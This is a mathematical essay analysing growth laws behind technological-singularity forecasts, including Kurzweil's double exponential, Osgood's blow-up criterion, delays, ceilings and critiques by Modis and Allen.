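To solve this, let u = ln W. The rate of change of u is (dW/dt)/W, so dividing the equation by W gives

du/dt = 1 + u

The quantity 1 + u therefore grows exponentially. If W = 1 at the start, then u = 0, so 1 + u = eᵗ and

W = exp(eᵗ − 1)

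This is a double exponential, and it does not require spending to grow. The appendix gives exp(eᵗ) instead, which solves a different equation, dW/dt = W ln W, starting from W = e. The error makes W too large by a factor of e, about 2.7, at every date, but does not change its growth rate.

Moravec obtained the correct solution in 2003. He also found that a slightly stronger logarithmic factor restores the singularity. For example, dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)² gives x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. Exponents of 1.1 and 1.01 on the logarithmic factor also produce a singularity, but at a later time.

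Kurzweil chose the form partly to avoid growth that reaches infinity in finite time. In the appendix, he rejects power laws with an exponent above 1 and dW/dt = C^W, which is Moravec's exponential model with a different base. His reasons are that matter and energy appear to be finite and that "the trends to date match a double exponential process".

Finite resources are a weak reason to prefer the logarithm, because they limit a double exponential too. According to Sandberg, physics limits a one-kilogram, one-metre system to storing about 10⁴³ bits. Under Kurzweil's equation, knowledge that initially grows by 5 percent a year increases by a factor of 10⁴³ in 92 years.

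Avoiding a singularity does not make growth slower over the periods that matter. The table compares Kurzweil's equation with an exponential and with a power law whose exponent is 1.1. All three start from 1 with the same growth rate.

| Time, t | Exponential, dx/dt = x | Power law, dx/dt = x^1.1 | Logarithmic term, dx/dt = x + x ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 |
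| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | 10⁶⁴ |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10¹⁰ | over 10³⁵¹⁸ |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | over 10⁹⁵⁶⁵ |

The double exponential stays above the power law until the last instant before t = 10, and by then both have long since passed any physical limit. Anyone who thinks the power law grows too fast to be believable should therefore find Kurzweil's equation even less believable.

The match with past trends is also weak support for the logarithmic term, because falling doubling times fit a hyperbola too. Even a perfect double exponential would not favour the logarithm over Kurzweil's other explanation, growing spending, which produces the same kind of curve. The two explanations together do not give a double exponential. If spending grows exponentially and the logarithmic term is also present, 1 + ln W grows double-exponentially and knowledge itself grows as a triple exponential.

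### Does the value of networks justify the logarithm?

Kurzweil bases his argument for the logarithm on the value of networks. If each of a network's n users gets a benefit proportional to ln n, the network's total value is proportional to n ln n. Kurzweil says the Internet becomes more valuable to him when it doubles in size, but not twice as valuable. If a network grows from one million users to two million, ln n rises by only 5 percent.

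Kurzweil contrasts this with Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a network is proportional to n², and calls that law an overstatement. The appendix says that the logarithmic estimate "can be shown" to be reasonable, but gives no derivation.

Later research disagrees about whether Metcalfe's law holds. The reading list *‘Metcalfe’s Law’ tag* includes a 2005 paper by Odlyzko and Tilly titled as a refutation of the law and a 2015 paper by Zhang and colleagues titled *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*. *Metcalfe’s Law* argues that the value of companies such as Facebook and Tencent rises with their size much as Metcalfe guessed. If so, Kurzweil's analogy would count against his argument, because replacing n ln n with n² would give dW/dt = W², which has a singularity at t = 1.

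However, both formulas estimate a network's value to its users or shareholders, while the model depends on the rate at which the network produces knowledge. A messaging service becomes more useful to a person when their friends join it, even if nobody discovers anything. The analogy also treats W, a stock of knowledge, as a number of users, and Kurzweil does not explain why the two should behave alike.

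This substitution also causes a mathematical problem, because the value of ln W depends on the unit of W. Users come in whole numbers, but knowledge has no natural unit. Changing the unit in a power law only changes the constant in front, but in Kurzweil's equation it can change whether knowledge grows or shrinks, since 1 + ln W is negative when W is below 1/e, or about 0.37. The equation therefore needs a meaningful amount of knowledge to count as 1, and the appendix does not define one.

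Ord gives a better argument for the same form, in which x is an actual number of researchers and the logarithm describes their productivity. Suppose x AI systems are doing research, and each contributes in proportion to ln x because it benefits slightly from the others' work. Then dx/dt is proportional to x ln x. Ord considers this plausible, but warns that duplicated work or a shortage of good ideas could easily change the power of x. If it fell from 1 to 0.99, growth would eventually become slower than exponential, while a power of 1.01 would produce a singularity.

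## When growth reaches infinity in finite time

Raising a power from 1 to 1.01 creates a singularity, and so does squaring Kurzweil's logarithmic factor. Moravec found this by solving each equation, which is practical only for convenient formulas. A simpler test for any law of the form dW/dt = f(W) is to add up the time knowledge takes to grow from its present level to infinity and check whether the total is finite.

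### Adding up the time

At level W, knowledge grows by f(W) a year, so a small gain dW takes dW/f(W) years. At a rate of 50 units a year, for instance, one more unit takes a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. Adding these times together for every small gain from the starting level W₀ upwards gives

t* = ∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, W becomes infinite at time t*. If the total grows without limit, W stays finite at every date. Ord derives the test in this way and calls it the blow-up condition. He adds that f(W) must be positive at every level from W₀ upwards, because growth would stop at any level where f(W) fell to zero, however steep the law became beyond it.

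The test is called Osgood's criterion, after William Fogg Osgood, who established it in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014). *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) gives a modern statement. For a reasonably smooth, positive f, a singularity occurs if and only if the integral is finite, and the integral's value is the exact date of the singularity.

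*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) also applies the criterion to cracks, which grow at a rate proportional to a power of their length. If the power is 1.5, a crack reaches 100 times its starting length after 90 percent of t*. A crack in an aircraft wing cannot grow longer than the wing is wide, but t* is still a useful estimate of when the wing will fail.

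The table applies the test to six laws. Each starts at W = e, about 2.718, where ln W = 1.

| f(W) | Time to climb from e to W | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| W | ln W − 1 | no finite time |
| W ln W | ln(ln W) | no finite time |
| W(ln W)² | 1 − 1/ln W | 1 |
| W^1.1 | 10(e^(−0.1) − W^(−0.1)) | 9.05 |
| W² | 1/e − 1/W | 0.37 |
| e^W | e^(−e) − e^(−W) | 0.066 |

Growth reaches infinity in finite time if the times for successive tenfold gains add up to a finite total. Under the exponential law, every tenfold gain takes 2.3 units of time, so the total has no limit. Under W², each takes a tenth as long as the one before, and under W^1.1 about 79 percent as long, so both totals are finite.

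The two logarithmic laws are closer to the border. Under W ln W, W takes 0.69 units of time to grow from 10 to 100, and the next two tenfold gains take 0.41 and 0.29. These times shrink roughly as 1/n, where n counts the tenfold gains, so their total grows without limit, though very slowly, as the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. Under W(ln W)², the same three gains take 0.22, 0.07 and 0.04 units. These times shrink roughly as 1/n², which is fast enough to keep their total finite.

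### The logarithmic ladder

Knowledge can grow much faster than Kurzweil's double exponential without reaching a singularity. For any growth law f(W) that has no singularity, let T be the time knowledge takes to reach W. Multiplying the law by 1 + T gives a faster law, under which knowledge reaches W in a time of only ln(1 + T). Since T grows without limit as W does, so does ln(1 + T), and the new law has no singularity either.

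Starting from dW/dt = W, with W = 1 at the beginning, the recipe gives one new factor at each step:

| f(W) | Time to reach W | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| W | ln W | exp(t) |
| W(1 + ln W) | ln(1 + ln W) | exp(eᵗ − 1) |
| W(1 + ln W)(1 + ln(1 + ln W)) | ln(1 + ln(1 + ln W)) | exp(exp(eᵗ − 1) − 1) |

The second row is Kurzweil's equation. The third gives a triple exponential, and each further factor adds another exponential. Moravec found these solutions with computer algebra. Ord uses plain logarithms, writing the laws as W log W, W log W log log W and so on. His versions have the same long-run behaviour.

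For every law in this sequence, raising the last factor to a power p above 1 brings the singularity back. In the units of the table, it comes at time 1/(p − 1), the same as when W itself is raised to the power p. The change to the law can be tiny. When W is 10⁴³, ln W is about 99 and ln(ln W) is about 4.6, so raising ln(ln W) to the power 1.01 speeds up growth by only 1.5 percent.

Moravec wondered what would happen if the ladder had infinitely many factors, and imagined a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". His own factors don't produce such a function, because they approach 1 so slowly that their product is infinite for every W above 1. Plain logarithms do produce one if the product W × ln W × ln(ln W) × … includes only the factors greater than 1. Knowledge then never becomes infinite, but it grows from 1 to e in one unit of time, to eᵉ (about 15) in the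 second, to about 3.8 million in the third, and to a number with over 1.6 million digits in the fourth.

This law eventually outgrows every law on the ladder. Ord's summary, that a singularity requires growth slightly faster than all the laws on the ladder, is therefore a good working rule, but such growth doesn't guarantee a singularity. No law marks the exact border, because the recipe turns any law without a singularity into a faster one that also has none.

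### The same start under different laws

In the next table, knowledge starts at W = 1 under every law and initially grows at 5 percent a year, so each law has a factor of 0.05 in front. The exponential law is written as e^(W−1) so that it equals 1 at the start. The entries show how many years knowledge takes to reach each multiple of its starting level.

| Law, dW/dt = 0.05 × | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinite |
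|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 46 | 138 | 276 | never |
| W^1.1 | 41 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| W(1 + ln W) | 24 | 41 | 54 | never |
| W(1 + ln W)(1 + ln(1 + ln W)) | 16 | 22 | 26 | never |
| e^(W−1) | just under 20 | just under 20 | just under 20 | 20 |
| W² | 18 | just under 20 | just under 20 | 20 |
| W(1 + ln W)² | 14 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Knowledge grows a millionfold almost a century sooner under the double exponential than under W^1.1, although only W^1.1 becomes infinite in finite time. After a century, knowledge under W^1.1 is still growing at only 10 percent a year, and after 150 years at 20 percent. Under the double exponential, the growth rate passes 70 percent in year 54. Adding one more factor to the ladder gives a quadruple exponential, which grows a millionfold in under 17 years, sooner than any law in the table, including the three that become infinite in year 20.

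A process with a singularity therefore isn't necessarily faster over the range that matters. If knowledge can grow only a trillionfold before it meets some limit, the W^1.1 process reaches that limit in 187 years and the double exponential reaches it in 67.

The three laws under which knowledge becomes infinite in year 20 also produce very different growth before then. By year 19, knowledge has grown by a factor of 4 under e^(W−1), 20 under W², and about 180 million under W(1 + ln W)². Ord therefore uses "singular growth" as the general term and keeps "hyperbolic" for power laws. A law such as W(ln W)² eventually grows faster than any hyperbola, but less of its growth comes in the last moments. Under e^W, growth lags behind every hyperbola until just before the end.

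### Spending and capital

Kurzweil's main model does not quite have the form dW/dt = f(W), because spending on computers follows its own schedule. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues prove a more general version of the test that covers this case. When dW/dt = a(t)f(W), knowledge becomes infinite in finite time only if the integral of 1/f(W) is smaller than the integral of a(t) over all future time.

In Kurzweil's model, f(W) = W and a(t) is proportional to spending. The integral of 1/W is infinite, so finite spending cannot produce a singularity, however steeply it rises. With W^1.1 the integral is 10. If knowledge starts out growing at 5 percent a year, a(t) takes 200 years to add up to 10 under constant spending, and 48 years if spending also grows by 5 percent a year. If spending shrank by 1 percent a year, the total would never exceed 5, and knowledge would level off at 1,024 times its starting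 level. Even a decline of half a percent a year would prevent the singularity.

The result changes if growth in knowledge also increases the research input. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do all the research. Leaving out constants, knowledge grows as dW/dt = KW^φ, where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and better technology adds to that stock through dK/dt = W. The product of the growth rates of W and K is W^φ. They show that if φ is above 0, knowledge eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate exceeds the square root of that product, W^(φ/2). Hence dW/dt is greater than W^(1+φ/2), which meets the blow-up condition.

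This agrees with the earlier rule that a singularity requires λ + φ to exceed 1 when research input rises in proportion to knowledge, since λ is 1 here. But even capital that accumulates more slowly than knowledge can produce a singularity despite weak returns to knowledge, as long as φ stays positive at every level, which is an empirical question.

### What a limited range can reveal

The blow-up condition depends on f(W) all the way to infinity, so, as Ord emphasises, no measurement over a limited range can settle whether there is a singularity. If knowledge grows according to 0.05W² until it has increased a millionfold, and then keeps the growth rate it has reached, it never becomes infinite. Yet until about ten minutes before the end of year 20, it is identical to a process that does. Conversely, knowledge could grow at a steady 5 percent for 691 years, increasing a quadrillionfold, then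 switch to a square law and become infinite in year 711.

The shape of the law's graph doesn't determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time either. The graph of W ln W curves upwards everywhere, yet this law produces no singularity. A law that always stays above half of W² does produce one, even if its graph repeatedly bends downwards. Small errors in f(W) therefore usually don't change the classification, unless they make growth stop somewhere.

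Economists often summarise a law by its elasticity, the percentage by which f(W) rises when W rises by 1 percent. For a power law, the elasticity is the power, so any value above 1 implies a singularity. For Kurzweil's law, W(1 + ln W), it is 1 + 1/(1 + ln W). This is 2 at the start, the same as for W², but falls to 1.30 after W grows tenfold and 1.07 after it grows a millionfold.

Someone who measured the elasticity at the start and assumed a power law would predict infinite knowledge in year 20, even though the true law has no singularity. For the first 46 years, until knowledge has grown about 8,100-fold, Kurzweil's law also has a higher elasticity than W^1.1, which does have a singularity. Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 is limited evidence for a singularity, and that changes in the elasticity matter too. These changes would be hard to measure near the border between laws with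 and without a singularity. When W is a million, the elasticity is 1.072 for W ln W and 1.080 for W(ln W)^1.1, which has a singularity.

### Is the double exponential a knife-edge case?

A knife-edge case is a result that requires a parameter to take one exact value. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) criticized growth models for relying on such a case, exactly constant returns to capital, which he called "a very nonrobust assumption". Exponential growth from dW/dt = kW^φ has the same weakness, since it requires φ to be exactly 1. No value of φ in this equation produces double-exponential growth.

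Ord points out that this argument depends mainly on assuming a power law. There is no strong reason to assume one. Anyone who thinks W log W has a real chance of being the right form must give double-exponential growth at least the same chance. Ord still considers the range between exponential and singular growth narrow in equations like these, though it becomes much wider once each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time.

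The double exponential is also less delicate than the argument suggests. W(a + b ln W) gives a double exponential for any positive a and b, so the constants don't need tuning. The power of W in front does matter eventually, but its effect can take a long time to appear. If knowledge initially grows at 5 percent a year, and the power in front of the factor 1 + ln W is 0.99, 1 or 1.01, knowledge grows a millionfold in 56, 54 or 52 years. With 1.01, it then becomes infinite in year 82, while with 0.99 the growth rate keeps rising until knowledge has increased 10⁴³-fold, and then falls.

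The knife edge therefore matters mostly at levels that knowledge may never reach. Over a millionfold range, a band of laws behaves almost like a double exponential. This makes Kurzweil's curve more plausible as an approximation but less informative, since a good fit would be weak evidence about whether the underlying law had a singularity.

### Changing the measure

As with chess ratings, the choice of measure can change the apparent growth law of knowledge or intelligence. Each rung of the ladder is the same process on a different scale. Under Kurzweil's law, 1 + ln W grows exponentially, and each further rung exponentiates the scale again.

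The same is true of the three growth laws that reach infinity in year 20. Suppose V starts at 1 and follows dV/dt = 0.05V². If W = 1 + ln V, then dW/dt = 0.05e^(W−1); if instead W = e^(V−1), then dW/dt = 0.05W(1 + ln W)². The same process can therefore show fourfold, twentyfold or 180-million-fold growth by year 19, depending on the measure, but all three measures become infinite in year 20.

The date stays the same because the blow-up integral adds up times, and relabelling the levels of knowledge does not change how long it takes to pass from one level to another. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each must grow without limit whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time, though growth may be super-exponential on one measure and not on the other. A claim that knowledge grows double-exponentially therefore has little content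 until someone specifies how to measure knowledge. Kurzweil's claim that computing power per dollar grows this way is much clearer, because that quantity has a definite unit.

A singularity can disappear if the new measure has an upper limit. Suppose a machine initially makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, and the average number of tasks per mistake grows hyperbolically, as 1,000/(10 − t), where t is in years. This number reaches 200 in year 5 and becomes infinite in year 10. Measured by the percentage of tasks done correctly, the same machine improves in a straight line, from 99 percent at the start to 99.5 percent in year 5 and 100 percent in year 10, which may be hard to achieve but is finite.

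Ord compares this with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the event horizon, the surface from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity, unlike the one at the centre, came only from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, an infinite number of tasks per mistake is real in one sense but results from the choice of measure. A growth law stated in such a measure could hold right up to its singular date without the breakdown that an infinite quantity usually implies.

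This matters for the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. It measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. Ord considers it somewhat similar to the average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the benchmark's kinds of task perfectly, at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

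Better software might, in principle, make the effective computing power of an AI system grow towards infinity. Ord doubts that this alone would make the system good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On other problems, performance might level off even with unlimited computation. A broader measure of ability would then stay finite when effective computing power became infinite.

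## Delays, discrete steps and ceilings

In the equations so far, every gain in knowledge speeds up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. Engineers have to design a faster chip, build it and install it before it can help with the next design. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but the loops in AI research are often much longer. Ord estimates that one trip around the loop takes seconds for redesigning the software that directs a model's work, months for improving how a model learns, and decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips.

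### Growth in rounds

If knowledge changes only at the end of each round, the differential equation dW/dt = f(W) becomes a difference equation, in which n counts the rounds:

W(n+1) = W(n) + f(W(n))

If W starts at 1 and gains f(W) = W² each round, its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In continuous time, the same rule makes W infinite at t = 1. In rounds of fixed length, W stays finite under any rule, however steep, because by any date it is the starting value plus finitely many finite gains.

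When W is large, adding W² to it is almost the same as squaring it, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm. W(n) therefore grows as a double exponential, very close to 1.598^(2ⁿ) − ½. Fixed rounds can thus also produce Kurzweil's curve, without growing spending or a logarithmic term. This result is also less sensitive to the exact assumptions, because with any power p above 1, the logarithm of W eventually grows by a factor of about p in each round.

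Growth in discrete rounds differs little from continuous growth while growth is slow. The table compares the continuous law dW/dt = 0.05W², under which knowledge initially grows at 5 percent a year, with a version in which the gains arrive once a year.

| Year | W, continuous feedback | W, yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 20 | 7.1 |
| 20 | infinite | 9.6 |
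| 23 | – | 53 |
| 25 | – | about 2,100 |
| 27 | – | about 2.4 billion |

With yearly rounds, nothing special happens in year 20. The enormous growth comes a few years later, and it is always finite.

Fixed rounds also slow growth under Kurzweil's logarithmic law, dW/dt = W + W ln W. Over five units of time, W grows from 1 to about 10⁶⁴ if growth is continuous, but only to about 650 if it happens in five rounds of one unit each. After n rounds, ln W is roughly proportional to n ln n, so W still outgrows every exponential but grows far more slowly than a double exponential. Kurzweil's equation gives his double-exponential curve only while the growth within each round is small.

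### Rounds that get shorter

The length of a round need not stay fixed. Ord calls it the generation time, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists for nuclear chain reactions. If T(n) is the length of the nth round, Ord proves that W becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in W add up to infinity.

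If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make W infinite. If the gains have a finite total, W never passes a certain level, however many rounds take place. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and W passes every level before that time is up.

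Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies W by 2^W. Starting from 1, W has 620 digits after four rounds, which take about two years. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to W. Starting from 0, W needs more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10. But the infinitely many rounds take only about 100.6 years in total, and W is infinite by then.

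Solomonoff's series of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meets both conditions, so his singularity does not depend on treating progress as continuous. Moravec noticed that it does not depend on repeated doubling either. Suppose every generation of computers takes the same amount of computation to design. If the nth generation runs n² times as fast as the first, all the design rounds together take 1.64 times as long as the first one. If it runs only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. The exact border between finite and infinite totals follows the same sequence of iterated logarithms as the blow-up condition for continuous growth.

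The slope of a curve can become infinite because each step rises further or because each step takes less time. These two causes look the same in a continuous equation. In the theorem, however, a singularity can occur only if the steps get shorter, and the gains per step must not shrink too fast. Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and so treats super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case for this kind of feedback.

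### Generation time and doubling time

The doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much W grows in it. A loop that doubles W in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. In the example with yearly rounds, the doubling time is about 27 days in the round that ends in year 27 and about 14 days in the next, and it keeps halving towards zero. The generation time remains one year throughout, and growth never reaches a singularity.

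Doubling times that shrink towards zero are therefore a sign of super-exponential growth but not of a singularity. Kurzweil's record of falling doubling times does not measure generation times. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### A fixed delay

Delays can also enter a continuous equation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, suppose that AI systems do all the research but that improvements take a time D to reach them. The research input then depends on knowledge as it was at time t − D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on knowledge now:

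dW/dt = δ W(t)^φ [kW(t − D)]^λ

The constant k converts knowledge into research input, and φ is below 1. If r = λ/(1 − φ) is above 1, W would become infinite in finite time without the delay, but any fixed delay, however short, prevents this.

The reason is that during the first stretch of time of length D, the delayed research input comes entirely from before the stretch began. That input is already known and finite, so W can grow only by a finite amount. The same is then true of each later stretch.

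The equation also gives the speed of growth. If B stands for W^(1−φ), it simplifies to

dB/dt = C B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. B is now roughly its own earlier value raised to the power r, so its logarithm is multiplied by about r in each period D. The precise result is that, for r above 1, ln(ln W) divided by t approaches (ln r)/D. This is double-exponential growth, and its pace depends on the delay.

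Li and colleagues illustrate this with r = 1.386 and knowledge that at first grows fast enough to double every 4.5 months. Without a delay, W becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, W has grown only about tenfold by then, and its logarithm doubles every 6.4 months in the long run. With a one-month delay, the logarithm would double every 2.1 months.

The theorem holds only if the delay applies to the whole research input. If even 1 percent of the AI researchers benefited from new knowledge immediately, their work alone would restore the singularity. A delay that shrinks fast enough also allows a singularity. But the delay does not have to be long, and real research always has some delay.

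### Improvements that arrive at random

In a separate model by Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies W by some factor. The average wait between them falls as W rises. Infinite growth in finite time is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the sizes of the improvements. Randomness can therefore neither start an explosion that the smooth equation rules out nor prevent one that it predicts.

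Chance does widen the range of possible dates. The next table uses the same r and initial growth, for which the smooth equation gives 16.65 months.

| Each improvement multiplies W by | Average date, months | Range with 90 percent probability, months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7 percent |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14 percent |
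| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20 percent |

If progress comes in a few large jumps, the waits between them don't average out as they would over many small steps, so one slow discovery near the start can delay everything that follows.

As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty in the forecast shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. If each improvement doubles W, the time remaining has a 90 percent chance of lying between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time, both at the start and just before the end. Uncertainty about r has a larger effect. If r might be barely above 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to arrive eventually.

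An observer might also recognise the acceleration late. Li and colleagues imagine one who sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and only has to decide, with a 5 percent risk of error, whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating at one specified rate. If improvements are 1 percent each, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months and leaves about 10 months on average. If each improvement doubles W, the observer needs only nine, but these take 17.3 months and leave less than two months.

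The waits in this model can become arbitrarily short, so the model meets Ord's condition on generation times. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the random version, its singularity also disappears.

### Ceilings

Growth can also end because W stops rising. Ord lists several limits for AI, some much lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict a chaotic system. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each reach their limits much earlier, so an intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself.

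In the equations, a ceiling is usually a damping term that is negligible at first and cancels growth at some level. Subtracting such a term from the exponential law gives the logistic equation, dW/dt = kW(1 − W/K), whose solution is an S-curve that levels off at K.

The same can happen with faster growth laws. If dW/dt = 0.05W²(1 − W/1,000), W cannot pass 1,000. It reaches 10 in year 18, only 17 days later than it would without the ceiling, so data from those 18 years would contain almost no evidence of the ceiling. W reaches half of the ceiling in year 20.1 and 99 percent of it in year 20.2.

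Another limit, which Ord finds particularly likely, is a minimum generation time. Suppose each round raises W by 10 percent. While people do all the research, a round takes a year, so W grows exponentially at 10 percent a year. Then AI systems begin to take over, and each round becomes 10 percent shorter than the last. If rounds kept getting shorter at this rate, W would become infinite ten years later. Suppose instead that no round can take less than a month.

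The rounds reach that minimum after 9.2 years, when W has grown almost tenfold. Until then, W grows much as it would if it were heading for a singularity. Afterwards it grows exponentially again, now more than tripling every year. In year 10, when W would have become infinite without the minimum, it is about 23 times its starting level. If there is also a ceiling at a million times the starting level, W approaches it around year 19 and levels off.

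This is the sequence that Ord considers quite plausible: a slow exponential, a period of acceleration, a faster exponential and a plateau. None of these stages has to be a double exponential. Growth is double-exponential if the gain per round, as a proportion of W, keeps growing after the rounds have stopped getting shorter. The faster exponential could still be dramatic, since research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

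### Does every growth curve level off?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had fitted an S-curve to the turning points of evolution, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that ceilings rule out a singularity. Natural growth never stays exponential, he wrote, and S-curves only look exponential in their early part.

Modis correctly calculates that an exponential is 15 percent above the matching logistic curve when the logistic has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. So if a process still looks exponential, its ceiling is at least about seven times its present level. Because this calculation sets no upper limit on the ceiling, it doesn't support an argument against the Singularity.

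Modis estimates the maximum by comparing growth processes with trees. A seedling below a tenth of its final height can easily die, and Modis argues that a process below a tenth of its final size likewise "cannot possibly have a serious impact on society". A process that already has such an impact could then grow at most about tenfold. The history of computing contradicts this rule. Computers already mattered a great deal in 1990, when chips had about a two-thousandth as many transistors as in 2012, assuming one doubling every two years.

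Fitting S-curves to early data is also unreliable. Modis's fit to world population in the twentieth century levels off at around ten billion. A fit to the last two thousand years puts the ceiling at 1.75 trillion, more than a hundred times higher. Modis allows that both could be right if further S-curves follow the present one. In that case, a ceiling fitted to one period does not limit growth in the next.

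The list of 28 turning points that Modis and Kurzweil both used allows a more direct test. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) says that an exponential trend should have produced five more by now, but he counts none. The S-curve puts the next two around 2033 and 2078. The failed prediction is evidence against the exponential, but it is weaker evidence because historians usually recognise turning points only in hindsight.

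Kurzweil replies that new paradigms replace exhausted ones, and that the whole series will level off only after the Singularity. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is finite but high enough to make it hard to see beyond. This claim does not require W to be infinite, so a sufficiently distant ceiling would not affect it.

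Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one. In this picture, the small curves become longer and taller up to the middle of the large curve, then shorter and lower. A technology whose product cycles have shrunk to about a third of their longest length is already about 87 percent exhausted. So Modis thinks shortening cycles, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration, indicate that growth is ending.

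Under Ord's theorem, shortening cycles lead to unlimited growth if the gains add up to infinity, and to a plateau if their total is finite. The length of the cycles is therefore not enough to establish which will happen. To support the plateau, Modis would need to show that successive paradigms bring smaller and smaller improvements, not just that they arrive faster.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised a different objection in 2011, writing with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised and complicated the knowledge they need for the next advance. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that understanding the brain well enough to write that software by 2045 would take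 a massive acceleration of science.

In a similar argument quoted by the essayist Gwern, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

The 70 percent is √2 divided by 2, which assumes that the original team could only design a mind as intelligent as itself. But in the example, the team designed one twice as intelligent. Correcting this gives the rule W(n+1) = 2√W(n), so successive minds have intelligence 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. Even then, intelligence levels off only because every designer starts from scratch and has the same amount of time. If each one builds on the work of the last, the square law gives linear growth without limit.

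A brake of this kind is therefore different from a ceiling. Ord notes that diminishing returns that follow a power law slow growth but never stop it. To rule out acceleration, Allen and Naam would need to show that the difficulty of each advance grows faster than the researchers' capability, so that r stays below 1 even when AI systems do the research. The complexity of the brain does not show this, because it affects how hard the problem is, not how quickly the ability to solve it improves.

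Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay. He said *The Singularity Is Near* had already answered the claims that Moore's law will end, that software lags behind hardware and that the brain is too complicated. But if successive paradigms last equally long and each multiplies computing power by the same factor, the result is only ordinary exponential growth.

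Growth is double-exponential only if each paradigm brings a larger multiple than the last, or if the time a paradigm shift takes keeps halving at regular intervals, as Kurzweil estimates it does. He would need to show that the multiples do not shrink as the paradigms get shorter, and that the time needed to develop and build a new technology can keep falling. Once that time reaches a minimum, equal multiples give only exponential growth.

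## What the record of computing prices shows

Kurzweil's direct evidence for a double exponential is the price of computation. For the 2001 essay, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. On a graph where exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved upwards.

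### The fitted curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the data:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Its base-10 logarithm rose from −5 in 1900 to 9.4 in 2000, so $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours at the start of the century and 2.5 billion every second at the end.

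The doubling times follow from the slope of the logarithm. Since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, log S equals 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11, where x is the number of centuries since 1900. The changing part grows at a rate of ln 3.4/100, or 1.22 percent a year, so log S gains 0.0734 × 3.4ˣ a year. Each doubling adds 0.301 to log S. The doubling time in years is therefore

0.301/(0.0734 × 3.4ˣ) = 4.1/3.4ˣ

This is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2026. It halves every 57 years.

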